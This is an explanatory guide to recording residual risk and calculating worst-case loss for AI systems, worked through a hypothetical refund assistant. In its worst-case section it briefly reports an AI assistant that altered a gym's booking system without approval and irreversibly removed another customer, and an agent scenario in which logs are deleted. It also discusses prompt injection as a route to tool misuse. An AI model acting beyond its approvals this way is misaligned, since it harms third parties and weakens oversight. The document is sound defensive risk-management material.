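# Documenting residual risk in AI systems and calculating worst-case impact

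## What residual risk means

Residual risk is the risk that remains in an activity after protections are in place. The term comes from general risk management, and organisations now apply it to AI systems, which nobody can make free of failure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that writes voluntary technical standards, warns against trying to eliminate risk entirely. Its *Framing Risk* (2023) says such attempts can be counterproductive, because some incidents will happen anyway and the effort can waste resources needed for worse risks. An organisation that uses an AI system therefore has to know what risk remains, and how much harm it could cause, before deciding to accept it.

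A hypothetical retailer uses an assistant built on a language model to handle refund requests. The assistant reads customers' messages, can see 400,000 customer records and can issue refunds of up to $500 each. It receives 2,000 requests a day.

### Hazards, failures and harm

A hazard is a source of possible harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), which tries to bring AI researchers back to the vocabulary of safety engineering, describes hazards as conditions that can lead a system to harm health, life, assets or the environment. The refund assistant's power to pay out money and its access to customer records are both hazards. They are present even when the assistant works correctly, because the retailer wants it to have them.

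A failure happens when a system stops performing a required function, or performs it outside its specified limits. A failure mode is a specific way of failing, such as paying a refund on an order that never existed, or quoting one customer's address to another. Harm is the damage somebody suffers. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, Srivastava (2026) defines a consequence as a harm of a stated kind to a stated party, with its severity, reach, duration and reversibility. Naming the party matters because a retailer could otherwise list only its own losses and leave out those of its customers. NIST counts individuals, groups, communities, society and the environment, as well as organisations, among those that can suffer harm.

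Risk combines how likely a harmful event is with how bad it would be. "The assistant can issue refunds" describes a hazard. A statement of risk would also include how often the assistant is likely to pay a false claim, how much each false payment would cost, and who would bear that cost.

Failure and harm can each occur without the other. Suppose the assistant approves a refund to the wrong account, but a clerk cancels the payment before it leaves the bank. The system failed, but nobody lost anything. Now suppose the retailer has told the assistant to refuse every claim that arrives more than 30 days after delivery. By following that rule, the assistant meets its specification but harms customers who are legally entitled to a refund. Misuse can also cause harm without a system failure, as when a thief uses a shopper's password to request a refund and the assistant grants it as designed.

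Srivastava treats these routes to harm separately from harm that results from a failure. An earlier model by Srivastava and Sah assumed that harm requires a failure, which simplifies the mathematics but leaves out the 30-day rule. Khlaaf similarly argues that AI researchers who equate safety with a system doing what people intended confuse safety with meeting requirements, whereas safety engineers also ask what harm a system does *while* it meets them. A log of malfunctions will therefore miss some of the harm, and a low error rate does not by itself show that the risk is low.

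A control is a measure that makes a failure less likely, limits its effect or detects it. A cap on the size of a refund limits the effect, and an alert on unusual payments detects the failure. Srivastava uses the narrower term "deployment control" for a control that must operate outside the model's own judgment. Training that makes a model wary of suspicious claims is a control, but not a deployment control. The distinction matters because a model that has gone wrong may lose its wariness at the same time.

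Inherent risk is the risk of the same system before counting the effect of any controls. Few organisations would run the system without controls, but inherent risk is still worth recording because controls can fail. In R-BED, a system counts as high-consequence if the potential harm is severe or irreversible. Such systems face stricter rules, and adding a control does not lower the classification. If the retailer could classify its assistant as low risk because a clerk approves the payments, nobody would have much reason to check whether the clerk reads them.

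### Two definitions of what remains

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, contains two definitions of residual risk. The opening chapter uses "risk remaining after risk treatment", which comes from ISO Guide 73, an international vocabulary of risk management. In a later provision, Manage 1.4, NIST asks organisations to document the negative residual risks to end users and "downstream acquirers" (those who obtain the system from someone else), and defines residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks".

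The two sound interchangeable, and they agree when a control either works completely or does not exist, but they can differ when a control works partly. In another invented example, a document-translation service would misstate a number in 100 documents a month without controls, but a checking program catches and corrects 90 of those. The service also drops a paragraph from 5 documents a month, and nothing checks for that. Every faulty document in this example does the same amount of harm.

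Under the after-treatment definition, the residual risk is 15 faulty documents a month, 10 with wrong numbers and 5 with missing paragraphs. Under the literal wording of Manage 1.4, it is 5, because the risk of wrong numbers has a mitigation and so is not an unmitigated risk. A generous reading takes "unmitigated risks" to mean the unmitigated *part* of each risk, which gives 15 again. But NIST's advice beneath the definition only partly supports that reading. NIST tells organisations to document risks that they have accepted, transferred or subjected to "minimal mitigation", and a program that catches nine errors in ten is more than minimal mitigation.

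The after-treatment definition is better to work with because it still counts a risk that has been only partly controlled. Other writers also tend to use it. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), a paper on autonomous robots, credits NIST with the after-treatment definition and does not mention the other. It also clarifies that residual risk is the potential for harm that remains after treatment, not the harm left over once something has gone wrong.

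The word "sum" in Manage 1.4 is also hard to apply literally. Fifteen documents can be added up only because each is assumed to do equal harm. The refund assistant's harms can't be added this way, since a false refund costs dollars, while a leaked address compromises somebody's privacy or, in a bad case, their safety. Srivastava declines to put prices on non-monetary harms so that they can be added to financial ones. "Sum" is still partly right, because minor risks can accumulate into a serious one, as van Lier and colleagues point out, and an organisation that examines its risks only one at a time may not notice. The word is perhaps best read as an instruction to consider all the remaining risks together, whether or not they yield a single number.

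Both wordings belong to version 1.0 of the framework. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the US administration now uses in place of artificial intelligence. *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026) reports that the draft keeps the four functions and 72 subcategories of version 1.0. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 8 February 2027.

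### Accepted, transferred and unknown risk

The after-treatment definition also has a weakness, because "treatment" can be read too broadly. NIST lists four responses to a risk: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept. Mitigation means adding or strengthening controls, and avoidance means giving up whatever creates the risk, as the retailer would by removing the assistant's power to pay. Both change what can happen to people. Transfer and acceptance may not, yet an organisation that has done either could sincerely say it has treated the risk.

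Organisations usually transfer risk through insurance, warranties or contracts. Suppose the retailer buys a policy that covers the cost of a data breach, and the assistant then discloses a customer's home address to a stranger. The insurer pays the retailer's legal bills, but the stranger still has the address. A contract under which the model's supplier reimburses the retailer also moves the cost without reducing the harm to the customer. An insurer might insist on better controls before it sells the policy, and those controls could reduce the harm, but the reduction would come from the controls rather than the policy. To account for harm to the customer, an organisation should calculate the residual risk after its controls alone and record separately who pays under any transfer.

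Accepted risk is residual risk that someone with the authority to accept it has decided, on the record, to tolerate. Residual risk exists whether or not anyone has made that decision, and it can remain in a running system for years without anyone considering it. NIST blurs this distinction in its notes on Manage 1.4, where it applies the term "residual risk" to risks that organisations choose to accept or transfer. Read literally, that would exclude risks nobody has made a decision about, which are surely among those most worth documenting.

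Putting the available controls in place does not automatically make the remaining risk acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues argue that a low risk may still be unfair, and that whether it is justified depends partly on who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can obtain protection or redress. With the refund assistant, the retailer's managers can accept the risk to the 400,000 customer records, but the customers bear it and may not know that the assistant exists. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, but that judgment is separate from establishing what the risk is.

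Unknown risk is harder to classify, partly because the term has more than one meaning. It can refer to a risk that an organisation has identified but cannot measure. NIST notes that an inability to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low, so the organisation should leave the probability column blank rather than enter a zero. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, advise developers to track important risks even when they cannot measure them.

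In the other situation, nobody has thought of the risk. It is part of what remains after the controls, but it cannot appear in any document, so a documented residual risk covers only what somebody has identified. An organisation can prepare for unidentified risks in a general way. NIST's framework, as Barrett and colleagues describe it, includes procedures for responding to a previously unknown risk once it is discovered, and mechanisms for switching a system off.

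### The model and the system around it

In the literature on AI risk, a provider develops an AI model or system and supplies it to others, and a deployer puts it to use. In the invented case, an AI company provides the language model and the retailer deploys the assistant. A company that builds a system and runs it for its own customers is both a provider and a deployer.

The retailer deploys much more than the model it obtained. Srivastava uses the term "configured system" for a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, memory, workflow, controls and operating context. For the refund assistant, this includes the retailer's written instructions, the connection to the payment system, the $500 limit, the access to customer records, and any staff who review what the assistant does. If any of these changes, the retailer has a different configured system, even if the model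 is the same.

This is why a test of the model alone does not describe the deployment. The assistant's two main hazards, the payments and the records, come from permissions that the retailer granted, not from the model. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks in the United States, observes in a framework for its examiners that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting (OCC, 2026). Ranking the two by benchmark score would give the opposite order.

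Most of the controls lie outside the model as well. Srivastava gives the example of a claim that a server check rejects refunds over the limit, whatever the model produces. Testing the model alone cannot show whether that claim is true, because the test does not include the server. *R-BED* includes a worked example with its own made-up refund agent, in which measuring only task performance can hide a serious weakness in a control. This example illustrates the argument but does not test it, and nobody has yet validated the method empirically.

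Residual risk also depends on the conditions of use. NIST cautions that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real settings. The refund assistant reads messages from anyone, including people who may try to give it their own instructions (prompt injection), and a test with ordinary questions will not show how it handles them. Khlaaf goes further and argues that when a general-purpose model has no defined operating conditions, the number of possible uses makes risk assessment intractable. Khlaaf proposes a method from self-driving cars, where engineers specify the conditions under which a vehicle is supposed to behave properly and assess its hazards against those conditions.

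A provider's tests are still useful to the retailer. They can reveal dangerous capabilities and weaknesses that a shop lacks the staff and access to find, and Barrett and colleagues want developers to look in particular for failures that could affect many deployments at once. But according to NIST, developers often do not know how others will use their system, and deployers may not recognise that their own use carries risks the developer never saw. If the retailer raised the refund limit from $500 to $5,000, its risk would change even though the provider's test results would all still be correct.

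## How to record known failure modes and missing protections

A risk register is the maintained list of a system's risks, with the controls, owners and decisions for each. The risk changes whenever the retailer alters the refund limit, the written instructions or the model, so an entry like "may pay false claims, medium risk" is of little use a few months later. Nobody can tell which version of the assistant it describes, how anyone found the problem, or whether the problem still exists.

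### What a usable entry contains

An entry begins by identifying the version of the configured system, the failure mode, the condition that triggers it and the people affected. The trigger matters a great deal with language models because an assistant may handle a thousand ordinary requests correctly and then fail nearly every time a message contains a certain kind of instruction, a pattern that an average error rate would hide.

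The entry then lists the evidence that the failure happens, the control against it, the proof that the control works, and the risk that remains with the control in place. Evidence of the failure and proof of the control need separate fields because people easily mistake one for the other. For example, a log of false refunds is evidence that the assistant makes mistakes, but not that the program meant to stop those refunds would stop them.

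The remaining fields are the owner, the decision, the review date and the changes that would void the entry. The owner should be a person or post with the power to change something. NIST suggests that organisations document who will maintain, re-verify and monitor a system after deployment, and how often. The decision might be to fix the problem, restrict the system, accept the risk or stop, and "no decision yet" is also acceptable. Scheduled reviews are meant to catch slow changes, such as a new kind of fraud, and the list of voiding changes covers sudden ones, such as a new model.

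### Four states of protection

A register with a single column for "mitigation" can merge four situations that call for different work. They could all occur in the refund assistant:

- A tested control. The server rejects refunds above $500, and staff have tried to force larger payments through it and counted the results. The remaining job is to repeat the test when something changes.
- An untested control. The retailer has an alert for unusual payments, but nobody has ever set it off on purpose. Somebody needs to.
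- A known failure with no control. Testers have persuaded the assistant to reveal another customer's address, and nothing stands in the way. The retailer must build a control, remove the access or decide to live with the risk.
- An unexamined part. Customers sometimes write in languages other than English, and nobody has checked how the assistant responds. The retailer has to look before it can say anything about the risk.

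Untested controls are probably the easiest to misread, because they look like protection on paper. Srivastava proposes rating controls on four ascending levels. A control is "present" if it exists, "designed" if someone has reviewed its design, "observed" if it has met a threshold fixed before the test, and "verified" if an independent party has confirmed the result. A control that misses its threshold stays at "designed", however carefully the team measured it. For the most serious harms, an organisation may rely on a control only once it reaches "observed", and Srivastava expects it to reach "verified".

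The ladder also applies to human reviewers. Suppose a clerk approves each refund. The retailer could plant refunds it knows to be wrong among the genuine ones, at a normal workload, and count how many the clerk stops. It should also count the good refunds the clerk rejects, since a clerk who rejected everything would catch every planted error but be useless. If the clerk cannot block a payment, Srivastava treats the claim of human oversight as refuted without a count.

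An unexamined part of the system needs an explicit "unknown" in the register. Entering zero would make it look like the safest part, so it would fall to the bottom when managers sorted by risk, and they would have no reason to examine it later. Leaving the cell blank is more honest, but many spreadsheets treat a blank as zero in a multiplication, so writing "unknown" with a reason is safer. Under Srivastava's rule, the record must hold either an upper limit on the risk or an explicit statement that no estimate is possible.

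A test with no failures does not justify recording a failure rate of zero. In Srivastava's invented example, testers try 25 times to push an oversized refund past a server check, and the check blocks every attempt. That result is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.7%. Because the designers had set a maximum of 10% beforehand, the claim that the check works remains unresolved. Repeating the test with 60 attempts and no failures lowers the upper bound to 6%, which is low enough for a small pilot but far too high for general release.

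### Failure mode and effects analysis

Before a team can record failures it has to find them, and many engineers do so with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The method dates from 1949 and first appeared in a US military standard. Ford brought it to car manufacturing in the 1970s, and carmakers now require it of their suppliers. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a white paper from the German car industry's quality centre, sets out seven steps. Applied to the refund assistant, they would go roughly as follows:

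1. Planning. The team decides what the analysis covers and looks for an earlier analysis to start from. The retailer might include the order database and the payment connection but leave out the bank.
2. Structure. The team lists the parts and how they connect: the model, its instructions, the program that checks orders, the payment system.
3. Function. It writes down what each part must do. The order check, for instance, must block a refund when no matching order exists.
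4. Failure. It traces a chain from cause to failure mode to effect. The database omits purchases made in shops (cause), so the check passes a false claim (failure mode) and the retailer pays it (effect).
5. Risk. It lists the existing controls and rates the failure for severity, occurrence and detection.
6. Improvement. It chooses actions, gives each one an owner and a deadline, carries them out and confirms that they worked.
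7. Documentation. It reports the results, including how effective the actions were.

The ratings in the fifth step run from 1 to 10, and 10 is the worst on all three scales. A severity of 10 means the failure could endanger someone without warning. An occurrence of 10 means the cause arises often, and a detection rating of 10 means existing checks would almost certainly miss the problem. Teams traditionally multiplied the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, then worked down from the highest number until time or money ran out.

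Multiplying the ratings can give very different failures the same priority. A failure with severity 10, occurrence 2 and detection 2 scores 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. It could kill someone, though it is rare and existing checks usually catch it. A failure with severity 2, occurrence 4 and detection 5 also scores 40, but at worst it annoys a customer. The ratings only show order, so a severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily five times as bad. Probabilities and sums of money can be multiplied meaningfully, as in Srivastava's formula for expected loss, because a probability of 20% is twice a probability of 10%.

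AIAG (2008), the manual of an American car industry group, already suggested that teams should not use the risk priority number as their main way of assessing risk. In 2019 the American and German industry bodies published a joint handbook that replaced the number with "Action Priority" (AIAG, 2019). A team looks up its ratings for severity, occurrence and detection in a table, which gives a priority of high, medium or low. Severity has the most weight, then occurrence, then detection. If the priority is high, the team must either make an improvement or justify in writing why it is leaving things as they are. The American engineering body SAE International (2021) added the same method to its own standard but still lets teams use the risk priority number.

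In Barsalou (2022), *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, ratings of 10, 6 and 2 and ratings of 2, 6 and 10 both multiply to 120, but Action Priority rates the first, a life-threatening failure, as high and the second, a trivial one, as low. It does not separate the pair that scored 40, because both come out low in Barsalou's version of the table. The older approach covered such cases by requiring attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its score (Quality Digest, 2020). A register for an AI system should keep a rule like that and record severity in its own column, whichever method sets the order of work.

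Barsalou also simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings to compare the workload under two rules. Acting on every score of 100 or more would require 5,141 actions, while acting only on high priorities would require 3,199. The rules would also pick out different failures, since 249 high-priority combinations scored below 100 and 625 low-priority ones scored 100 or more. The simulation spread the ratings evenly across the scales, which is unlikely in a real factory, and it cannot show whether either rule prevents more accidents.

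FMEA fits AI systems less well than it fits car parts. Khlaaf points out that engineers developed it for hardware components that fail at random and at measurable rates, while software fails systematically, through faults in its design. If the refund assistant obeys instructions hidden in a customer's message, anyone who learns the wording can reproduce the failure, so an "occurrence" rating based on last month's traffic is a poor guide to how often it will happen next month. Khlaaf adds that FMEA's focus on individual parts misses failures that arise only from the whole system, and recommends hazard assessment methods designed for complete systems. Barsalou notes that FMEA also does not consider failures that require several events to coincide.

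These objections apply mostly to the ratings. Listing what each part must do and asking how it could fail is still a reasonable way to find entries for a register, as long as nobody assumes the list is complete. The car industry's scales also don't give good ratings to protections that are unproven or missing. In corrections to the joint handbook, AIAG (2020) gives a new and unproven test method a detection rating of 7. A system with no monitoring control gets the worst possible monitoring rating, 10.

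### Evidence that expires

Even good evidence goes out of date, because it describes the system as it was on the day of the test. R-BED, which Srivastava published in November 2026, addresses this with an "Evidence Validity Register". Each record contains a claim, a reference to the test behind it, and the exact configuration tested, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions, data and controls. It also includes the test's conditions, date and uncertainty, and names an owner. Each record must have a review date and may also have a hard expiry date, after which nobody may rely on the evidence.

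The record also lists the parts of the system on which the evidence depends, and how closely. When a part changes, the effect on the evidence follows from the size of the change:

| Size of the change | Evidence depends heavily on the changed part | Evidence depends partly on it | Evidence barely depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | Review | Nothing to do | Nothing to do |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | Nothing to do |
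| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means that the organisation cannot use the evidence for new decisions until it repeats the test, although an existing authorisation can continue until a stated deadline. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported returns to "unresolved", and whoever authorised the system must reconsider the authorisation. In Srivastava's refund example, a major change of model invalidates one of four evidence records, requires a retest for another and a review for a third, and does not affect the fourth. This spares the organisation from having to repeat every test whenever anything changes, a rule it would probably soon stop following.

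The scheme depends on people declaring the dependencies correctly. If a record lists none, any change larger than a patch triggers a retest, which is a sensible default. A long series of small patches is harder to handle, because each could seem harmless even though together they change the assistant's behaviour. Srivastava acknowledges that the rules do not cover this and suggests that organisations set their own limit on accumulated changes. Expiry dates offer some protection against this problem, and against suppliers changing a model without telling their customers.

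The evidence register, like the rest of R-BED, has not been tested in use. It exists as a specification and a demonstration script that runs on invented data, and its suggested time limits are only illustrative. Its main ideas are at least plausible, because they resemble ordinary engineering practice.

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published in September for public bodies, is simpler than R-BED. A small team could start using it in an afternoon, while R-BED would take longer. Teams identify risks from a list of questions, score each from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and multiply the two scores. They then compare the result with the organisation's risk appetite and choose how to treat the risk. They may record this in the toolkit's workbook, or in their own register if it tracks the risks, mitigations and owners well enough for people to observe and update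 them.

The multiplication has the same problem as the risk priority number. A catastrophic event that is highly unlikely scores 1 × 5 = 5, and so does a negligible one that is almost certain. The lowest likelihood band covers anything under 5% and the highest anything over 80%, but neither specifies a time period. Suppose the refund assistant wrongly approves 1% of requests. The chance of an error on a single request falls in the lowest band, but with 2,000 requests a day, at least one error every day is almost certain. A team could therefore justify a score of 1 or 5 for the same failure. The scale also has no value for "unknown", although the toolkit advises teams that lack past data to combine expert judgment with experiments.

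The toolkit's minimum list of risks, mitigations and owners does not include proof that a mitigation works. A careful team would add a column for this proof, since the guidance elsewhere recommends regular testing and warns that treatments can lose their effect. One suggested treatment is to warn users that they rely on the system's output at their own risk, which the toolkit classes as transferring the risk. A register that showed only whether a risk had a treatment would count that warning as protection, although the output would be no more reliable. The toolkit links reassessment to events such as a model update or a new release, and tells teams to continue it until the system is retired. R-BED goes further by tying each piece of evidence to a configuration and a date.

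### Two entries for the refund assistant

The following entries use invented figures and combine the fields described above, with an extra row for the state of protection.

| Field | Wrong refund | Exposed customer record |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Assistant 3.2: November model, instructions v14, order check v5 | Assistant 3.2: November model, instructions v14, record access v2 |
| Failure mode | The assistant approves a refund for goods the customer never bought | The assistant gives one customer's address to another person |
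| Trigger | A customer describes a plausible purchase that never took place | Someone poses as another customer and asks the assistant to confirm the delivery address |
| People affected | The retailer, and honest customers if it tightens its rules in response | Any of the 400,000 customers on file, especially anyone hiding from a violent partner |
| Evidence | Staff audited 1,000 past requests and found 10 wrong approvals | Testers obtained an address in 3 of 50 attempts |
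| Control | A program outside the model blocks payment if it finds no matching order. It covers website orders but not shop purchases | None. The instructions mention privacy, but nothing outside the model enforces them |
| Proof that the control works | Staff sent the program 200 false approvals in the usual mix. It blocked 180, and all 20 misses were shop purchases | None |
| State of protection | Tested control for website orders, no control for shop purchases | Known failure with no control |
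| What remains | About 2 wrong refunds a day, possibly 6, of up to $500 each. More if thieves discover the gap | The whole inherent risk. The number of real attempts is unknown |
| Owner | Head of payments | Head of customer data |
| Decision | The finance director accepts the remainder until the review date, while staff add shop purchases to the database | None yet. The managing director must decide by the review date whether to withdraw access |
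| Review date | 7 March 2027 | 18 December 2026 |
| Changes that void the entry | A new model or new instructions void the audit. A new order check or database voids the test | A new model, new instructions or any change to the records the assistant can open |

The estimate of two wrong refunds a day combines the audit with the test. The assistant wrongly approved 1% of the audited requests, which is 20 a day at its volume, and the order check stopped nine in ten wrong approvals in the test. Both samples are small. At the pessimistic ends of their 95% confidence intervals, the assistant wrongly approves 1.8% of requests and the check misses 15% of those, which leaves five or six wrong refunds a day.

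That calculation assumes that the mix of website and shop purchases among false claims stays the same. The check catches false claims for website purchases and misses those for shop purchases, which currently make up one in ten. A thief who discovered this would claim for a shop purchase every time, so the entry has to state which claims the check misses as well as how many.

The exposed-record entry has no daily figure because the retailer cannot calculate one. Testers succeeded in 6% of attempts, but nobody knows how many real customers or criminals will try. Multiplying 6% by 2,000 requests would treat every shopper as an attacker, and entering zero because nobody has complained would be worse. The managing director can still decide without the number, because the entry shows that the failure is real, that its effects may be irreversible and that nothing prevents it.

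### Whether registers change decisions

A register can become paperwork that staff fill in to satisfy an auditor and never open before changing the system. There appears to be no study of how often this happens with AI risk registers, or of whether keeping one changes an organisation's decisions. One of the seven hypotheses Srivastava lists for future testing is that teams can complete the records at an acceptable cost and that doing so changes at least one decision or safeguard.

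The closest evidence comes from research on AI assessments more generally. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) report that most existing approaches lack empirical evidence that they are usable or effective. They tested their own framework, which relies on interviews and a rubric of good practice, on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. The trial found specific problems in the systems, which is mildly encouraging. But the researchers who ran the trial had also designed the framework, and finding a problem does not necessarily change a decision. Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies.

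FMEA has a much longer record, but there is also little evidence that it affects decisions. Barsalou recounts a university that used the method to assess new housing and identified high renovation costs as a possible failure. The university changed the design so that it could rearrange the interior rooms easily, and the failure's severity rating fell from 7 to 3. The analysis seems to have changed a decision, but this is a single case, and an organisation's rating of its own improvement is weak evidence. Widespread use in the car industry does not show that FMEA affects decisions, because carmakers require their suppliers to use it. VDA QMC argues that early analysis saves money on rework and recalls, but gives no figures.

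The car industry has tried to stop teams from reducing risk on paper alone. VDA QMC's analysis includes a step to confirm that an action worked, and AIAG states in its corrections that if a team takes no action, the risk of failure does not change. Srivastava goes further and makes permission to operate depend on the record. Every authorisation expires, within 90 days for the highest-priority risks, and an expired authorisation counts as none. Neglecting the register would therefore stop the system, whereas neglecting an ordinary register has no immediate effect. But managers might renew every authorisation without reading it, and Srivastava concedes that a record can satisfy all the rules and still describe an unsafe system.

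Until someone does the research, an organisation can check its own register by counting how many entries in the past year led someone to remove a permission, add a control or delay a release, and how many passed their review date while the system kept running. If none of the entries led to a change, the organisation is probably keeping the register as a formality, unless the system was already unusually safe.

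## What counts as the worst case, and how to calculate it

The refund entry in the retailer's register estimates about two wrong payments a day in ordinary conditions, but not how much the retailer could lose if a thief took control of the assistant over a holiday weekend. Most people would call that loss the worst case, but they use the phrase for at least five different things. A figure that suits one decision can be badly wrong for another.

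### Five meanings of "worst case"

The worst conceivable outcome is limited only by imagination. For example, someone could use a leaked address to find and kill a customer, and the scandal could then bankrupt the retailer. Imagining such outcomes helps an organisation look for hazards or decide whether to enter a line of business, but it doesn't produce a figure for worst-case impact.

The maximum possible loss is the largest loss the system could cause if every control failed except those the calculation assumes will work. It helps an organisation decide what powers to give a system and which limits to build. *Probable maximum loss*, an entry in Insurer Brain's online insurance glossary, describes a similar idea, a theoretical maximum in which every conceivable factor works against the insured. In a warehouse fire, the alarm would sound late, the sprinklers would be dry and the whole building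 would burn down.

The probable maximum loss is the worst loss that an insurer thinks is likely. Insurers use it to decide how much of a risk to keep and how much to pass on to other insurers. According to the glossary entry *Probable Maximum Loss (PML)*, the estimate includes a failed sprinkler or a late alarm only if it seems reasonable to assume such failures. Underwriters can disagree about what is reasonable. For the 1969 paper *Is “Probable Maximum Loss” (PML) a Useful Concept?*, McGuinness collected definitions of the term from more than 100 underwriters over four years and found no two that fully agreed.

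McGuinness argued that the definitions of probable maximum loss lacked a stated probability. If that probability is set at 99%, an insurer can rank past claims by the share of the insured amount they used up and take the share that 99% of them did not exceed. An estimate that is too high wastes money on reinsurance, and one that is too low exposes the insurer to claims that upset its results. Few organisations that deploy AI have a comparable record of past losses, so a probable maximum loss for the refund assistant would be a guess, although the term suggests an actuarial calculation.

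The UK government uses a "reasonable worst case" to prepare for emergencies. In July, it published the current edition of its public list of national risks, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines a reasonable worst case as the worst plausible version of a risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. According to an internal method paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario should be "challenging yet plausible". For a future pandemic, planners assume that half the population falls ill, although the government says the true share could be higher or lower. The government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) states that such a scenario does not predict what is most likely to happen.

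Srivastava's similar concept, "stressed loss", is the loss in a severe but plausible scenario with its assumptions listed. It doesn't require a probability, because the purpose is to find out whether the organisation could cope. The retailer might plan for thieves who discover the gap in its order check and obtain 60 false refunds over a weekend, at a cost of $30,000. It could use that figure to decide how many staff to keep on call. But it would be the wrong figure for deciding what the assistant may do, because nothing limits the thieves to 60 refunds.

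Product law uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable". Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, a product must be safe in normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use, and the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. This test helps a manufacturer decide what to design against and warn about, and it can help a court decide who is responsible after an accident, but it does not set an amount for the worst case. It can also widen over time, since a surprising kind of attack becomes foreseeable once it is well known.

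### The rule for models that use tools

Deciding what an assistant may do requires knowing the maximum possible loss. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that if a model can call tools, the impact of a prompt injection is the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. The article describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". It has powers that the attacker lacks, and the attacker may be able to talk it into using them.

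The rule leaves the model's judgment out of the calculation. To apply it to the refund assistant, the retailer can imagine a thief at a terminal connected to the payment system and the customer database. The thief would ignore the assistant's instructions about when to grant a refund, so the worst case depends only on what the payment system and the database would allow.

Although David C wrote the rule for attacks, it also gives an upper limit on what a model could do with its tools by mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, discussed such a case in August. According to a news report, an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The assistant was carrying out its user's request,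 and the booking system allowed the changes.

A model can also do harm with words alone, for instance by telling thousands of customers that they have no right to a refund. The retailer should therefore count the ability to send messages as a tool.

### Six steps

To turn the rule into a figure, an organisation can work through these steps:

1. List every action the system can take and every record it can reach, including those nobody intends it to use. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to count access keys and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's potential "blast radius", meaning the area that a failure could damage.
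2. Find the largest single effect of each action, such as the biggest payment it can make.
3. Multiply by the highest rate possible, since an attacker can send far more requests than customers do.
4. Multiply by the time until someone stops the system. The clock runs until the system has actually stopped, so it includes any delay in finding a person with the authority to switch it off.
5. Add the knock-on effects, and mark those that nobody can reverse. Srivastava sorts actions into four classes: those with no outside effect, those that a system can reverse automatically, those that take effort or compensation to reverse, and those that are irreversible.
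6. Reduce the total only for limits enforced outside the model. A payment cap on a server counts. A sentence in the model's instructions doesn't, and neither does its training.

The first and fourth steps are probably the easiest to get wrong. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterparts in allied countries, describes a hypothetical agent that approves purchases. Its owner gives it broad access to finance, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments. A list of only the agent's own tools would leave out anything the other agents do based on its output.

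The attack in this scenario also takes longer to discover because the attacker acts under the agent's identity, so the logs look legitimate. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an employee asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. Deleting logs can also delay discovery of what the agent did. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs, and an organisation that hasn't done so should assume a longer time in the fourth step.

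### The refund assistant

The assistant can pay refunds, open customer records and send messages. The payment system already rejects any refund above $500. Suppose it also accepts at most 2,000 refunds a day from the assistant. The server enforces both limits, so the retailer can count them when calculating the worst case. If 2,000 were only the usual number of daily requests, it would not be a limit.

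Suppose also that nobody notices the theft for three days, until finance staff return from a long weekend and compare the refunds with the goods that came back. The maximum possible loss is then:

2,000 refunds a day × $500 × 3 days = $3,000,000

The retailer's alert for unusual payments might shorten the three days, but nobody has tested it, so the worst-case calculation leaves it out. The calculation also leaves out the program that checks orders, because it would not stop a thief who knew about its gap for shop purchases.

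Now suppose the retailer's payment system caps the assistant's refunds at $50,000 a day. The most the retailer could lose in three days is then $150,000, down from $3 million, even though the model is as easy to fool as before. If the retailer wrote the same cap into the assistant's instructions instead, the worst case would still be $3 million.

The time until discovery matters as much as the cap:

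| Refund limit | Stopped after 1 day | Stopped after 3 days | Stopped after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 refunds of $500 a day | $1 million | $3 million | $30 million |
| The same, with a cap of $50,000 a day | $50,000 | $150,000 | $1.5 million |

Srivastava asks organisations to include a failure of monitoring in the scenarios for their most serious harms. For the retailer, such a scenario would have the employee who compares the refunds on leave, and the 30-day column might then be the realistic one.

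The cap may also be too low for legitimate refunds. Spread over 2,000 requests a day, $50,000 is $25 each, which may be enough for a shop that sells socks but not for one that sells furniture. A thief who used up the cap every morning would also block everyone else's refunds for the rest of the day. That disruption belongs in the register beside the $150,000.

The two totals show how large a loss the retailer has made possible by giving the assistant its powers, and a manager can compare them with what the business could survive. Srivastava warns that this nominal exposure is not an estimate of loss, and the retailer's bank might recover some of the money. The likelihood of such a loss has to be estimated separately.

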